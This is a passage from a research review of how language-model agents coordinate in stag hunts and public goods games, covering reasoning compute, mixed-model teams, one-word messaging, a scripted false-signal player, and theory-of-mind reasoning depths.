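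Models can also do poorly for different reasons. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies tasks in which an agent can help another without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining positions, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely showed any intention to withhold help and did badly because it made mistakes. More reasoning could correct mistakes like GPT-4.1-mini's but leave bargaining like o3's unchanged, or make it worse. A stag hunt has only four possible outcomes, and if current models already understand them at low effort, additional compute would correct few mistakes.

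Researchers can easily mistake differences between model generations for an effect of reasoning. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A researcher who compared older fast models with newer slow ones could conclude that reasoning sharply reduces or greatly increases cooperation, depending on the company.

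The same problem affects evidence about how models respond to a partner. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models adjusted to their partner's strategy more than instruction-tuned models did. When the prompt stressed a long horizon, one reasoning model's score for this adjustment rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while an instruction-tuned model's score stayed near zero. But in Affonso's data, turning on thinking hardly changed how strongly Haiku or Gemini responded to a partner's last move. Both models cooperated more often after the partner cooperated than after it defected, and thinking widened that gap by less than one percentage point. Training may therefore explain much of the difference that *SODE* found.

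If training makes an agent more responsive to its partners, a developer can't make it behave like an older, faster model by lowering its effort setting. Sorting agents by effort would then miss the trait that affects coordination.

### Studies of actual stag hunts

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, tested language models in a stag hunt with the same two-thirds threshold as the game used so far. Two copies of a model played ten rounds, earning 10 each for joint stag and 5 each for joint hare. A lone stag hunter got 1 and its partner 8. The benchmark scores payoffs on a scale from the worst possible to the best, so joint stag scores 1 and joint hare 0.44. This is more useful than a matching rate, which would count both outcomes equally.

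The comparison of reasoning models with conventional ones uses scores that combine the stag hunt with many other tasks. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o overall, while DeepSeek R1 scored slightly lower than V3. The stag hunt prompt also told every model to "first think carefully about what to do" and to write its thought and its action, so even the conventional models had to reason a little.

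A larger or more capable model isn't necessarily better at coordinating. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in one-shot games without messages and found that model size did not predict success.

Recent stag hunt experiments have varied the information agents receive rather than how much they reason. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies the effects of corrupting the public information that agents receive. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) studies who can see what in a ten-agent stag hunt. In that game, hare yields 12 for certain, and stag yields 20 only if all ten agents choose it. If the others choose independently, stag has the higher expected payoff only when each of them chooses it more than 94.5% of the time.

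In a group like that, even a small effect of compute could matter. If ten agents each hunt stag 95% of the time, the hunt succeeds in 60% of rounds, but if they each do so 90% of the time, it succeeds in only 35%. Sorting would still add little, because a group with five agents of each kind would succeed in 46% of rounds, compared with an average of 47% for two sorted groups.

No published study appears to vary only the reasoning budget in a stag hunt. If a model hunted stag 60% of the time at one budget and 50% at another, a basic study would need only about 385 independent one-off choices at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

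## Experiments that put different models in one group

Agents in a repeated game react to each other, so testing one model at a time can't show how a mixed group will perform. Several research teams have therefore put different language models in one group. In each experiment, the models differed in training as well as in how long they reasoned, and only some of the games were stag hunts.

### GPT-4o and o1 in a public goods game

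*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, a fast reasoner, with o1, a slow one. In the preprint, GPT-4o took an average of 1.85 seconds to respond and o1 took 25.89. OpenAI released both models in 2024 and has since replaced them.

Their main game has four players. Each starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a common fund, which the researchers double and divide equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of its 100 points, while each of the other three players gains 50. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. But a player always earns 50 points more by keeping its points, whatever the others do.

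In 100 one-off games, GPT-4o contributed 96 times and o1 contributed 20 times. Li and Shirado made the same comparison for models from four other companies and for a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the number of cooperative choices out of 100, first without extended reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
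| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then its Thinking version | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, then R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off, then on | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off, then on | 100, then 0 | 64, then 0 |

The comparisons for Claude and Qwen are the cleanest, because in each case Li and Shirado switched thinking on in a single model. Claude hardly changed, while Qwen stopped cooperating altogether. The table also shows that fast reasoners don't always cooperate, since DeepSeek V3 cooperated in only 3 of its 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

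Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. It contributed 96% of the time with a single step, less than 40% with five or six, and 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

These effects are much larger than those Affonso found for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the reason may be that Affonso's models wrote some text before choosing even with thinking off, whereas GPT-4o's baseline here was an immediate answer. Most of GPT-4o's drop came with the first few steps, so a model that writes even a short explanation may already choose like a slow reasoner. Affonso's games also lasted several rounds, which gives a model that thinks ahead a reason to cooperate.

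### Comparing the mixed groups with the midpoint

Li and Shirado then formed groups of four with zero to four copies of o1, filling the other places with GPT-4o. They ran each composition 100 times, and each group played ten rounds. After every round, the models received every member's choices and earnings, but they were not told how many rounds there would be.

Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3932 points in total, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals must exclude the points that players start with, because otherwise a group that never contributed would have 4000. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group can gain at most 4000 in ten rounds. The two totals therefore correspond to contribution rates of 98% and 18.5%.

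Groups earned less with each o1 that replaced a GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that mixing hurts. If every model had behaved as it did among its own copies, the total would still have fallen in equal steps, from 3932 with four GPT-4os to 3134, 2336, 1538 and finally 740 with four o1s. Mixing hurts only if mixed groups earn less than these totals, which for two of each model means less than 2336.

This game suits the test because it is additive, like Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, so regrouping players can't change the average unless their behaviour changes. Any gap between the mixed groups and the midpoint must come from the models reacting to each other.

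Li and Shirado plot the earnings of the two-and-two groups but don't give the total, which can be estimated from the contribution rates. To earn the midpoint of 2336 points, a group has to contribute 58.4% of the time. The two-and-two groups started at 57.5%, because GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%, and they ended below 50%. They therefore earned less than the midpoint unless contributions rose above their starting level for much of the game, which seems unlikely. A steady fall from 57.5% to 50% would give about 2150 points, or 8% less than the midpoint.

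The shortfall developed because GPT-4o's contributions fell more than o1's rose. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more copies of o1. Meanwhile, o1 contributed modestly more than it did in groups made up only of o1.

At first, mixing hurt only GPT-4o. At the models' starting contribution rates, GPT-4o would expect to finish the first round with 120 points in a two-and-two group, compared with 195 among its own copies. o1 would expect 195 in the mixed group and 120 among its own copies. As GPT-4o stopped contributing, o1 had less to gain from being grouped with it. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 eventually lost any advantage over a member of an all-GPT-4o group.

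The outcome might have been better if GPT-4o had kept contributing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of *SODE*, reasoning models cooperated more when steady cooperators made up 40% of their group, but instruction-tuned models did not. A slow reasoner may therefore cooperate more with a reliable partner, but GPT-4o became less reliable the longer it played with o1.

### Why this result may reverse in a stag hunt

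The public goods game is a social dilemma, but in a stag hunt a selfish player can do best by cooperating. With the payoffs used so far, if a partner hunts stag 95% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.80 points on average and hunting hare earns 2.95. The reasoning that led o1 to exploit GPT-4o would then lead it to hunt stag too, and the mixed pair could exceed the midpoint.

Repetition makes the two games more similar, as it does with the prisoner's dilemma. If all four players contribute only as long as everyone else does, a player that stops gets 250 points once and 100 in each later round, instead of 200 every round. Continuing to contribute is better if the chance of another round is above one third. The prompt described future interaction only as uncertain, without giving the models a probability.

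### Four different models in a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran a four-player stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. If all four players hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters get nothing. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do. If the other three choose independently, hunting stag gives a higher average score when each of them hunts stag with probability above 0.67, which is almost the same threshold as in the two-player game used so far.

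The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Some groups contained all four models, and others contained two pairs, with each pair from one model family. In half of the conditions, every player broadcast a single word before choosing. These messages were cheap talk, meaning that sending one carried no penalty and did not commit the player to a choice.

| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word each |
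|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one family | 52.2% | 100% |

This experiment provides little evidence about compute because all four were conventional instruction-tuned models, prompted to reason step by step before choosing. The two kinds of group differed in whether any partners came from the same family. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family may behave alike because of similar training or architecture.

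Even the benefit of shared training is uncertain, because one cautious model can make the hunt fail for the whole group. Suppose three of the models always hunted stag and the fourth always hunted hare. Every group of four different models would fail. If the researchers picked the two families in each paired group at random, half of those groups would leave out the hare hunter and succeed. Players in the paired groups would average 17.25 points over the three rounds, close to the 17.9 that Madmoun and Lahlou report. A 52.2% success rate could therefore arise even if players gained nothing from having a partner of the same family.

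Groups of four identical models would help to settle this. If the mixed groups did worse than the average of the same-model groups, combining the models would be doing harm. But when the hunt needs everyone, failing this midpoint test wouldn't necessarily mean that the models misunderstood each other. In the example above, three of the four same-model groups would succeed and one would fail, for an average of 75%, while the mixed group would always fail. Mixing would cause a real loss, but only because one model hunts hare.

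### What a single word can do

A one-word message was enough to overcome whatever kept the four models from hunting stag. Players soon settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words that didn't name the action, such as "together" and "cooperate", worked less well.

The payoffs gave players little reason to lie. A hare hunter gets 3 points whether or not the others hunt stag, so it gains nothing by tricking them into doing so. In the two-player game used so far, a player can gain from a false promise, so messages might be less trustworthy there.

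Madmoun and Lahlou say that GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, showed "identical patterns", with no cooperation until they could send messages. But the test, in their Appendix J, was a public goods game with punishment, not a stag hunt. The researchers multiplied the fund by four and divided it among four players, so each player got back every token it contributed and lost nothing by contributing. Messages raised cooperation from 0% to 100%. The appendix combines the results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, so readers can't tell from it whether the slow reasoner played differently from the fast ones.

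The payoffs in that test are also hard to explain. If everyone had contributed all 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, each player would have earned 800, but the reported average is 480. The games may have been shorter, the players may have contributed only part of their tokens, or punishment may have reduced their earnings.

When contributing did have a cost, with a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions among the four open models from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

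Some models can't make good use of a longer exchange. In *AsymPuzl*, Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025) gave two copies of a model different halves of the information needed to solve a puzzle. Pairs of GPT-5 and pairs of Claude 4.0 solved every five-piece puzzle, while pairs of GPT-3.5-turbo solved none and tended to ignore each other's messages. The paper reports no mixed pairs, but a strong model would probably struggle to help a partner that ignores its messages.

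### When the word is false

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested how easily a false message could break this cooperation, using the same four models and payoffs, with five rounds per game. In computer science, a "Byzantine" part of a system is one that may send misleading information. When every player was a language model sending its own messages, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds.

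The researchers then replaced one player with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Hunting stag could no longer succeed, but the other players still did it 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 50% over the whole game. They averaged 1.5 points per round, half what they could have got by always hunting hare.

A model's reaction to betrayal depended strongly on its family. In every game, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round and the others earned 0.45. All of them had the same prompt and output limit, so differences in training or architecture are a more likely explanation than compute settings.

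Some models also reacted differently in different groups. GPT-4o switched permanently in every game in groups of four, but in only 5 of 11 games in groups of five. Sorting agents by their behavior in one group could therefore fail once they have new partners.

Different models may also read the same message differently. In one game, every player signalled "stag" in the first round, but some capitalised the word and others didn't. GPT-4o took this as a possible sign of uncertainty and hunted hare. Copies of one model might be more likely to write the word the same way, which would give matched groups an advantage unrelated to compute.

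In this game, a single player that breaks its promises can lower everyone's score, including its own. A script that always promised to hunt stag but hunted hare half the time earned 2.64 points per round, less than the 3 it would have earned by always hunting hare. Its partners earned 2.37.

El Mir and colleagues also limited each player to seeing its two neighbours' messages. All four players hunted stag in 5% of rounds when they were told about this limit, and in 100% when they weren't. El Mir and colleagues attribute the difference to players reasoning about what the unseen messages might say. But part of it must come from the prompts' wording. The prompt that disclosed the limit included an instruction to consider unseen players and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", while the other had neither and didn't mention the number of players. Even when everybody could see every message,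 the success rate was 70% with the first kind of wording and 100% with the second.

Researchers can also create a mixed pair from a single model by giving each copy a different personality. *When Numbers Start Talking* (October 2026) does this in a repeated stag hunt, giving one agent a cooperative persona and the other a selfish one. It reports that these pairs cooperated more when they could write in ordinary language than when they used any of the numerical signals tested.

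### Teams of strong and weak models

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct midpoint test of mixed teams. Its agents explore, trade, build and fight in a simulated survival world. Some tasks need two or more agents to act together or in sequence. Others resemble a stag hunt, because an agent can take a safe reward alone or a larger one with a partner.

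Tessera and colleagues formed six mixed teams of three models. They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each played with two copies of itself. The scores below are percentages of the maximum reward for coordination tasks at the hardest setting.

| Mixed team | Average of same-model teams | Mixed team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | 7.2 | 5.9 | −1.3 |
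| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | 11.9 | 5.0 | −6.9 |
| The same three models in other roles | 11.9 | 8.6 | −3.3 |

Every mixed team fell short, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The team of GPT-5.4, Gemma and Qwen did slightly worse than three copies of GPT-5.4, which scored 4.2%, even though GPT-5.4 was the weakest coordinator of the three models. Roles also affected the results, and about half of the largest shortfall disappeared when Gemini was the miner instead of the warrior and the two Gemma models changed roles accordingly.

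Most teams played only ten games, so the individual differences are uncertain. Four of the six comparisons also rely on the same score, 17.5% for three copies of Gemini. If Gemini's true score were 13.5%, the bottom of its confidence interval, all six mixed teams would still score below their averages. The pattern is fairly convincing for these models, but it comes from one simulated world.

On ordinary tasks, by contrast, five of the six mixed teams beat their averages, and the mean gain was 1.1 points. Across both kinds of task, mixed teams scored 0.8 points lower on average.

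More reasoning helped teams of identical models coordinate. When Tessera and colleagues cut Gemini's reasoning to the lowest available setting, its coordination score dropped from 17.5% to 9.7%. Switching off Gemma's reasoning lowered its score from 8.8% to 5.5%. No team combined two reasoning settings of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixed team would score above or below the midpoint of that model's two scores.

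It does suggest how a mismatch in compute might hurt coordination. With full reasoning, Gemini sometimes wrote plans that gave an action for each of the next few turns. At the lowest setting, these plans almost disappeared, and its messages to teammates shrank from 132 characters to 53. A slow reasoner that plans several turns ahead may get little useful information from a fast one that doesn't. Messages mattered even more than reasoning, since Gemini's score fell to 5.3% without them. A one-off stag hunt has no later turns to plan, so this kind of mismatch would matter much less there.

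### Why mixed teams can still answer questions better

Studies in which teams answer questions often favour mixing models. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams chosen partly because their members made different mistakes did better than teams chosen only for each member's quality. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that when teams debate exam-style questions, their answers are less correlated if the team mixes model families, which is useful when one model can correct another's error.

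Correlated choices help in a stag hunt because they prevent mismatches. A mixed team's choices are less correlated, which makes it good at answering questions but can make it worse at coordinating.

Mixed teams can also gain by sharing what they find. In *AgentFugue* (2026), different models worked on long research tasks and exchanged notes through a shared hub. Every model did better than it did alone, and the weaker ones gained most. A weak model can use a strong one's notes even if the two work at different speeds, and neither loses anything if the other chooses a different approach.

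*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert member's performance, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert, because the members compromised instead of deferring to it. This comparison is stricter than the midpoint test, since a team can beat the average of its members and still do worse than the best one.

A stag hunt experiment could separate the effect of unequal ability from the effect of combining different models by adapting the design of *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026), which studies question-answering teams. The paper compares same-model teams with teams that mix models of similar ability and teams that mix weak, medium and strong models. To test compute in the same way, a stag hunt experiment could pair two models at the same reasoning setting, then pair two reasoning settings of one model.

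The agents in these studies played short games or worked on benchmark tasks with partners the researchers had chosen. None of the studies reports data from agents in everyday commercial use.

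## When partners reason about each other to different depths

Two agents can reason for equally long and still fail to coordinate, because each misjudges how far ahead the other is thinking. Researchers have built language-model agents that reason about their partners to a fixed depth and tested which depths work together. Their main game rewards partners for choosing differently, so the results don't carry over directly to a stag hunt.

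### Counting the steps

*Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what others believe and want. An agent's *theory-of-mind order* is the number of "I think that you think" steps it uses to predict its partner. Mu and colleagues define the orders as follows.

- An agent of order 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings and doesn't consider how the partner thinks.
- An agent of order 1 assumes that its partner is of order 0, works out what such a partner would do, and chooses the best reply.
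- An agent of order 2 assumes that its partner is of order 1. It first works out what the partner expects it to do, then how the partner will reply to that, and then its own best reply.

Economists call nearly the same idea *level-k* reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which a level-0 player has no beliefs about others and each higher level gives the best reply to the level just below it. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposed a variant in which each player expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits people's choices in many games.

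In all of these models, players assume that their partner reasons less deeply than they do. Two agents of the same order are therefore both wrong about each other, but in some games the mistake does no harm.

### Why equal orders fail when partners must differ

Mu and colleagues built agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, and ran each pairing 30 times. Each run of the game described earlier lasted 15 rounds worth up to 5 points each, for a maximum score of 75. The agents couldn't send messages, and every run began as if they had just made the same choice.

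Suppose both have just chosen A, and each remembers only the last round.

| Order | Expects the partner to | Own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose A again | Switch to B |
| 1 | Switch to B | Stay with A |
| 2 | Stay with A | Switch to B |

Two order-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and never score. Two order-1 agents never score either, because both stay with A. When an order-0 agent is paired with an order-1 agent, only one switches, so they score immediately. After that, the best reply at every order is to keep the same choice, so they score in every round.

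Mu and colleagues also tested agents that saw only how often their partner had chosen each option. In two other tasks, the agents had to reach separate targets on a grid without blocking each other, and in a fourth they cooked and delivered soup in a shared kitchen. The table gives the average score for the choice game and the average number of steps for the other tasks, where fewer is better. When the two agents' orders differ, it averages the results from both role assignments.

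| Orders | Score, last round remembered | Score, counts remembered | Steps, open grid | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

Runs stopped after 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen, and a failed run counted as the full number, so most of the unsuccessful pairs were failing outright. The model and the task were always the same, so differences in training can't explain the gap, though they might in the mixed teams of the last section. But the 30 runs aren't independent evidence. When agents remembered only the last round, they followed a nearly fixed rule, so every run of a pairing gave the same score.

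Mu and colleagues conclude that partners coordinate best when they are one order apart. In games with two choices, though, partners probably coordinate best whenever the gap between their orders is odd. Orders 0 and 2 fail together because they behave identically, and an agent of order 3 would behave like one of order 1. This rule is an inference, since Mu and colleagues didn't test order 3. Pairing orders 0 and 3 would be a good test. If the rule is right, they should score 75 despite being three orders apart.

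Camerer and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in a market-entry game. If every player expects the others to think exactly one step less, players at even levels enter when demand is low and stay out when it is high, while players at odd levels do the opposite.

### An agent that estimates its partner's order

An agent that doesn't know its partner's order can try to learn it during play. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that simulates three possible partners, one of each order, and tracks how often each simulation correctly predicts the real partner's choice. It then responds to the predicted choice. The Follow-the-Leader version always uses the simulation with the fewest mistakes so far. The Hedge version picks a simulation at random, with odds set by each simulation's weight, which falls by about 63% with each mistake.

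Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners fixed at order 0 or 2, and 70 with partners fixed at order 1. These scores are consistent with an agent that starts by assuming its partner is order 0. Such an agent would lose one round with an order 1 partner but none with an order 2 partner, which behaves like order 0 in this game. Hedge scored between 70 and 73 with all three.

When Follow-the-Leader played its own copy, it scored 0. Both copies start by assuming order 0, so both stay put. Each then sees that its partner stayed put, concludes that the partner is of order 1, and switches. Switching looks like order 0 or 2, so both stay put again. They learn at the same speed from the same evidence, and each always responds to its partner's previous move. Hedge averaged 68 against its own copy because its random picks eventually lead one copy to stay while the other switches. A little randomness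 can therefore help identical agents that need to act differently.

The orders mattered less when agents had a third option. They could choose A, B or C and still scored only if they differed, so two of the three possible replies to any choice scored, and choosing at random would earn 50 points on average. With one round of memory, the pairs that had scored 0 averaged between 41 and 66, while pairs one order apart averaged between 47 and 74. Mu and colleagues also raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes its answers more random, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the extra option and how much from the added randomness.

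### The same steps in a one-off stag hunt

In a stag hunt, the best reply is to match the partner's choice, so each order above 1 makes the same choice as the order below it. With the payoffs used so far, if order 0 hunts stag more than two thirds of the time, order 1 does best by hunting stag, and every higher order does the same. If order 0 hunts stag less often than that, every higher order hunts hare. An order-0 agent that picks at random hunts stag only half the time, so every higher order hunts hare.

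Camerer and colleagues describe the same pattern for players who expect a mixture of lower levels. In *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno (2016) prove that it holds for any mixture the players expect. Given a random level 0, the payoffs used here and the mixture that Camerer and colleagues use, with an average of 1.5 steps, a level-2 player expects its partner to hunt stag 20% of the time and a level-3 player expects 14%. Thinking further only makes players more confident in hare. In the snowdrift game, where the best reply is always the opposite of the partner's choice, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found instead that a player's choice can change from one level to the next and depends on the mixture the player expects.

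In a one-off stag hunt, the gap between two agents' orders doesn't affect their earnings if both are of order 1 or higher. Each agent gets 4 points if order 0 is assumed to hunt stag 70% of the time and 2 points if the assumed rate is 60%.

Mixing does hurt when one partner is an order-0 agent, which chooses at random. Two order-0 agents average 2.25 points each, and two agents that reason about order-0 partners average 2. A mixed pair averages 1.75, which is 0.375 below the midpoint of those two averages, as the sorting formula predicts for a stag hunt. In the mixed pair, the agent that reasons earns 2.5 and its random partner earns 1.

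The starting point also determines how group size and payoffs affect the result. Camerer and colleagues show that stag can be the right choice with one random partner but the wrong one with two, because both partners would have to hunt stag too. In the four-player stag hunt that Madmoun and Lahlou gave to language models, a successful hunt pays 10 and a hare pays 3. With two players and the same payoffs, stag would earn 5 on average against a random partner, so every higher order would hunt it. Stag would earn 2.5 with three players and 1.25 with four, so every higher order would choose hare.

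### Where the starting point comes from

According to *S Equilibrium* (2023), random choice is the usual assumption for level-0 play in abstract games, but level-0 play may depend on the game's features if some choices stand out. "Stag" may well stand out to a language model trained on many descriptions of the stag hunt as a story about cooperation.

Other conventions for level-0 players give opposite results. For their own games, Zhang and Sarkar assume that a level-0 player counts on every bonus without considering whether the opponent's choice will trigger it. In the stag hunt used here, such a player would most naturally hunt stag for the 4 points. They also mention choosing the action with the best worst case, which leads to the same choice in one of their games but to hare in the stag hunt, because a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter gets at least 2.

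Partners who reason to the same depth can still fail to coordinate if they start from different assumptions about each other. Suppose two agents are both of order 1, but one expects a partner who favors stag and the other expects one who chooses at random. The first hunts stag and gets 0, while the second hunts hare and gets 3. Copies of one model are more likely to start from the same assumptions.

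### When the hunters can see each other's moves

Repeated play can bring back the pattern of odd and even gaps. For example, Mu and colleagues' agents could be playing a repeated stag hunt in which one hunted stag and the other hare in the last round. An order-0 agent expects its partner to repeat its own last choice, so it copies that choice. An order-1 agent expects its partner to copy it, so it repeats its own choice. Two order-0 agents would swap choices every round and two order-1 agents would keep the same mismatch, so both pairs would average 1.5 points per player. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent would match from the next round on, earning 4 points each if the order-1 agent had hunted stag and 2 each if it had hunted hare.

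Agents of equal order are less likely to end up in this position because identical agents tend to match from the first round. A language model that kept getting 0 would probably also change its approach.

Depth can matter more when a hunt takes many moves. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) simulated two hunters who take turns moving along a line of 16 positions, one holding a rabbit and another a stag. Low-order pairs ended up at the rabbit and high-order pairs at the stag. An order-1 hunter assumes that its partner wanders without a plan, so it goes for the stag only if the partner happens to be well placed. An order-2 hunter can expect that, once it is near the stag, an order-1 partner will join in, so it has a reason to go there first. In the one-off game, a player can't encourage its partner by moving first.

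Yoshida and colleagues also had six people play 40 rounds each of a similar hunt on a grid with a computer partner. The computer mostly went after rabbits when it used a low order of reasoning and chased the stag when it used a high one. A model in which people estimate their partner's order and adjust to it explained the participants' moves better than one with a fixed order. This fits Gill and Prowse's finding that a player's depth of reasoning can depend on the partner.

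Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, simulated a multi-move stag hunt between hunters with equal or different reasoning depths. Pairs coordinated best when one hunter was at level 1 and the other at level 2 or higher, so some mixed pairs did better than equal ones. But these hunters misjudged probabilities in a way meant to resemble human behaviour, and hunters without that bias often failed to coordinate. The hunters preferred hare when they cared less about future rewards. Ferreira and colleagues warn that their assumption that level-0 hunters act randomly may be unrealistic. Like Yoshida and colleagues, they varied how many steps the hunters reasoned about each other, but did not use a language model or measure compute.

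### Longer reasoning need not include more steps about the partner

An agent's order is distinct from its test-time compute. A slow reasoner could spend thousands of tokens checking the payoffs of a stag hunt without considering what its partner expects, while a fast one could do one step of reasoning about its partner in a single sentence, such as "they will probably play safe, so I should too".

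In Mu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning depth and compute rise together because each extra order takes more calls to the model. An order-2 agent predicts its partner by simulating an order-1 agent, which in turn simulates an order-0 agent. But giving an order-0 agent more tokens wouldn't make it simulate its partner. When the adaptive agent cooked with a planning program, it classed the program as order 0 most of the time, although planning also takes computation.

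Zhang and Sarkar measured how many steps current models take. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with reasoning switched on where available. In their games, each depth up to nine or ten leads to a different choice. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other also gets a bonus of 24. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on.

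When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models could reason through many steps. Three of them gave the exact best reply in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, against opponents up to level 9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, mainly because it stopped one step short when the required depth exceeded four. It rarely got an individual step wrong, so calculating each step more carefully would have helped it little.

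The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. Even when those choices were fairly consistent, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the game about asking for money but below 3% in a bargaining game. Claude wrote that the opponent was thinking about Claude's own choice in 6% of trials, the lowest share of any model, and DeepSeek made the equivalent statement in 66%, the highest. Models were more accurate when they wrote this. DeepSeek's accuracy was 21% with such a statement and 10% without. The statement may not have caused the improvement, because the models may have written it more often in easier trials. But the shares show that switching on reasoning doesn't guarantee even one explicit step about the other player's thinking.

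In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues, without new data, that compute and context length limit how many levels deep a reasoning model can think about its partner. That is plausible for long chains of reasoning, but a model may stop before it reaches its limit. Two levels fit into a few lines, so the limit is unlikely to matter in a stag hunt.

The prompt can also change how deeply an agent reasons about its partner. Camerer and colleagues report that people sometimes take more steps of reasoning when an experimenter asks them what they think others will do. If language models respond the same way, asking for a prediction before each choice could make a fast reasoner take more steps, which would reduce the difference between fast and slow reasoners that the experiment is meant to test.

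A stag hunt is poorly suited to measuring depth because agents of every order from 1 up make the same choice in the one-off game. In any game, a single choice between two options can distinguish at most two depths. To test whether matching agents by compute also matches them by order, a researcher could run one model at several effort settings in games like Zhang and Sarkar's, then have the same agents play a stag hunt.

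### Matching agents by how well they predict each other

*Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal for grouping agents that differ in order. Each agent predicts what the others will do and prefers partners whose actions fit its predictions, rather than partners of equal order. An algorithm then forms groups in which no two agents would both rather work with each other than with their current partners. If a partner's actions differ too much from the prediction, the agent asks for a new match.

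The experiment used teams that wrote code, each with four engineers and a manager of order 1 or 2. The models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Cooperation was measured as the share of engineers whose actions the manager predicted correctly.

Without matching, order-1 managers outperformed order-2 managers by 1 to 10 percentage points after five rounds on one set of programming tasks, with each of the five models. Shao and colleagues suggest the order-2 managers were overthinking. But on a second set of tasks, order-2 managers did better with two models, worse with one and equally well with the other two, so the evidence that a higher order hurts is weak.

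With matching, cooperation rose for both orders, and order-2 managers did at least as well as order-1 managers with every model on the first set of tasks. Part of this rise was inevitable, because the method selects engineers whose actions the manager can predict, and the cooperation measure counts correct predictions. Code quality is a better test. On the first set, an ordinary team passed 85.4% of tests at the first attempt, a matched team with an order-1 manager passed 87.2%, and a matched team with an order-2 manager passed 90.0%. This comparison doesn't include a team with an order-1 or order-2 manager but no matching, so we can't tell whether the manager or the matching helped.

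In a stag hunt, two hare hunters can predict each other perfectly, so this method would keep them together at 2 points each when they could have had 4 by hunting stag. To avoid that, the method would have to account for what each partner hunts as well as how predictable they are.

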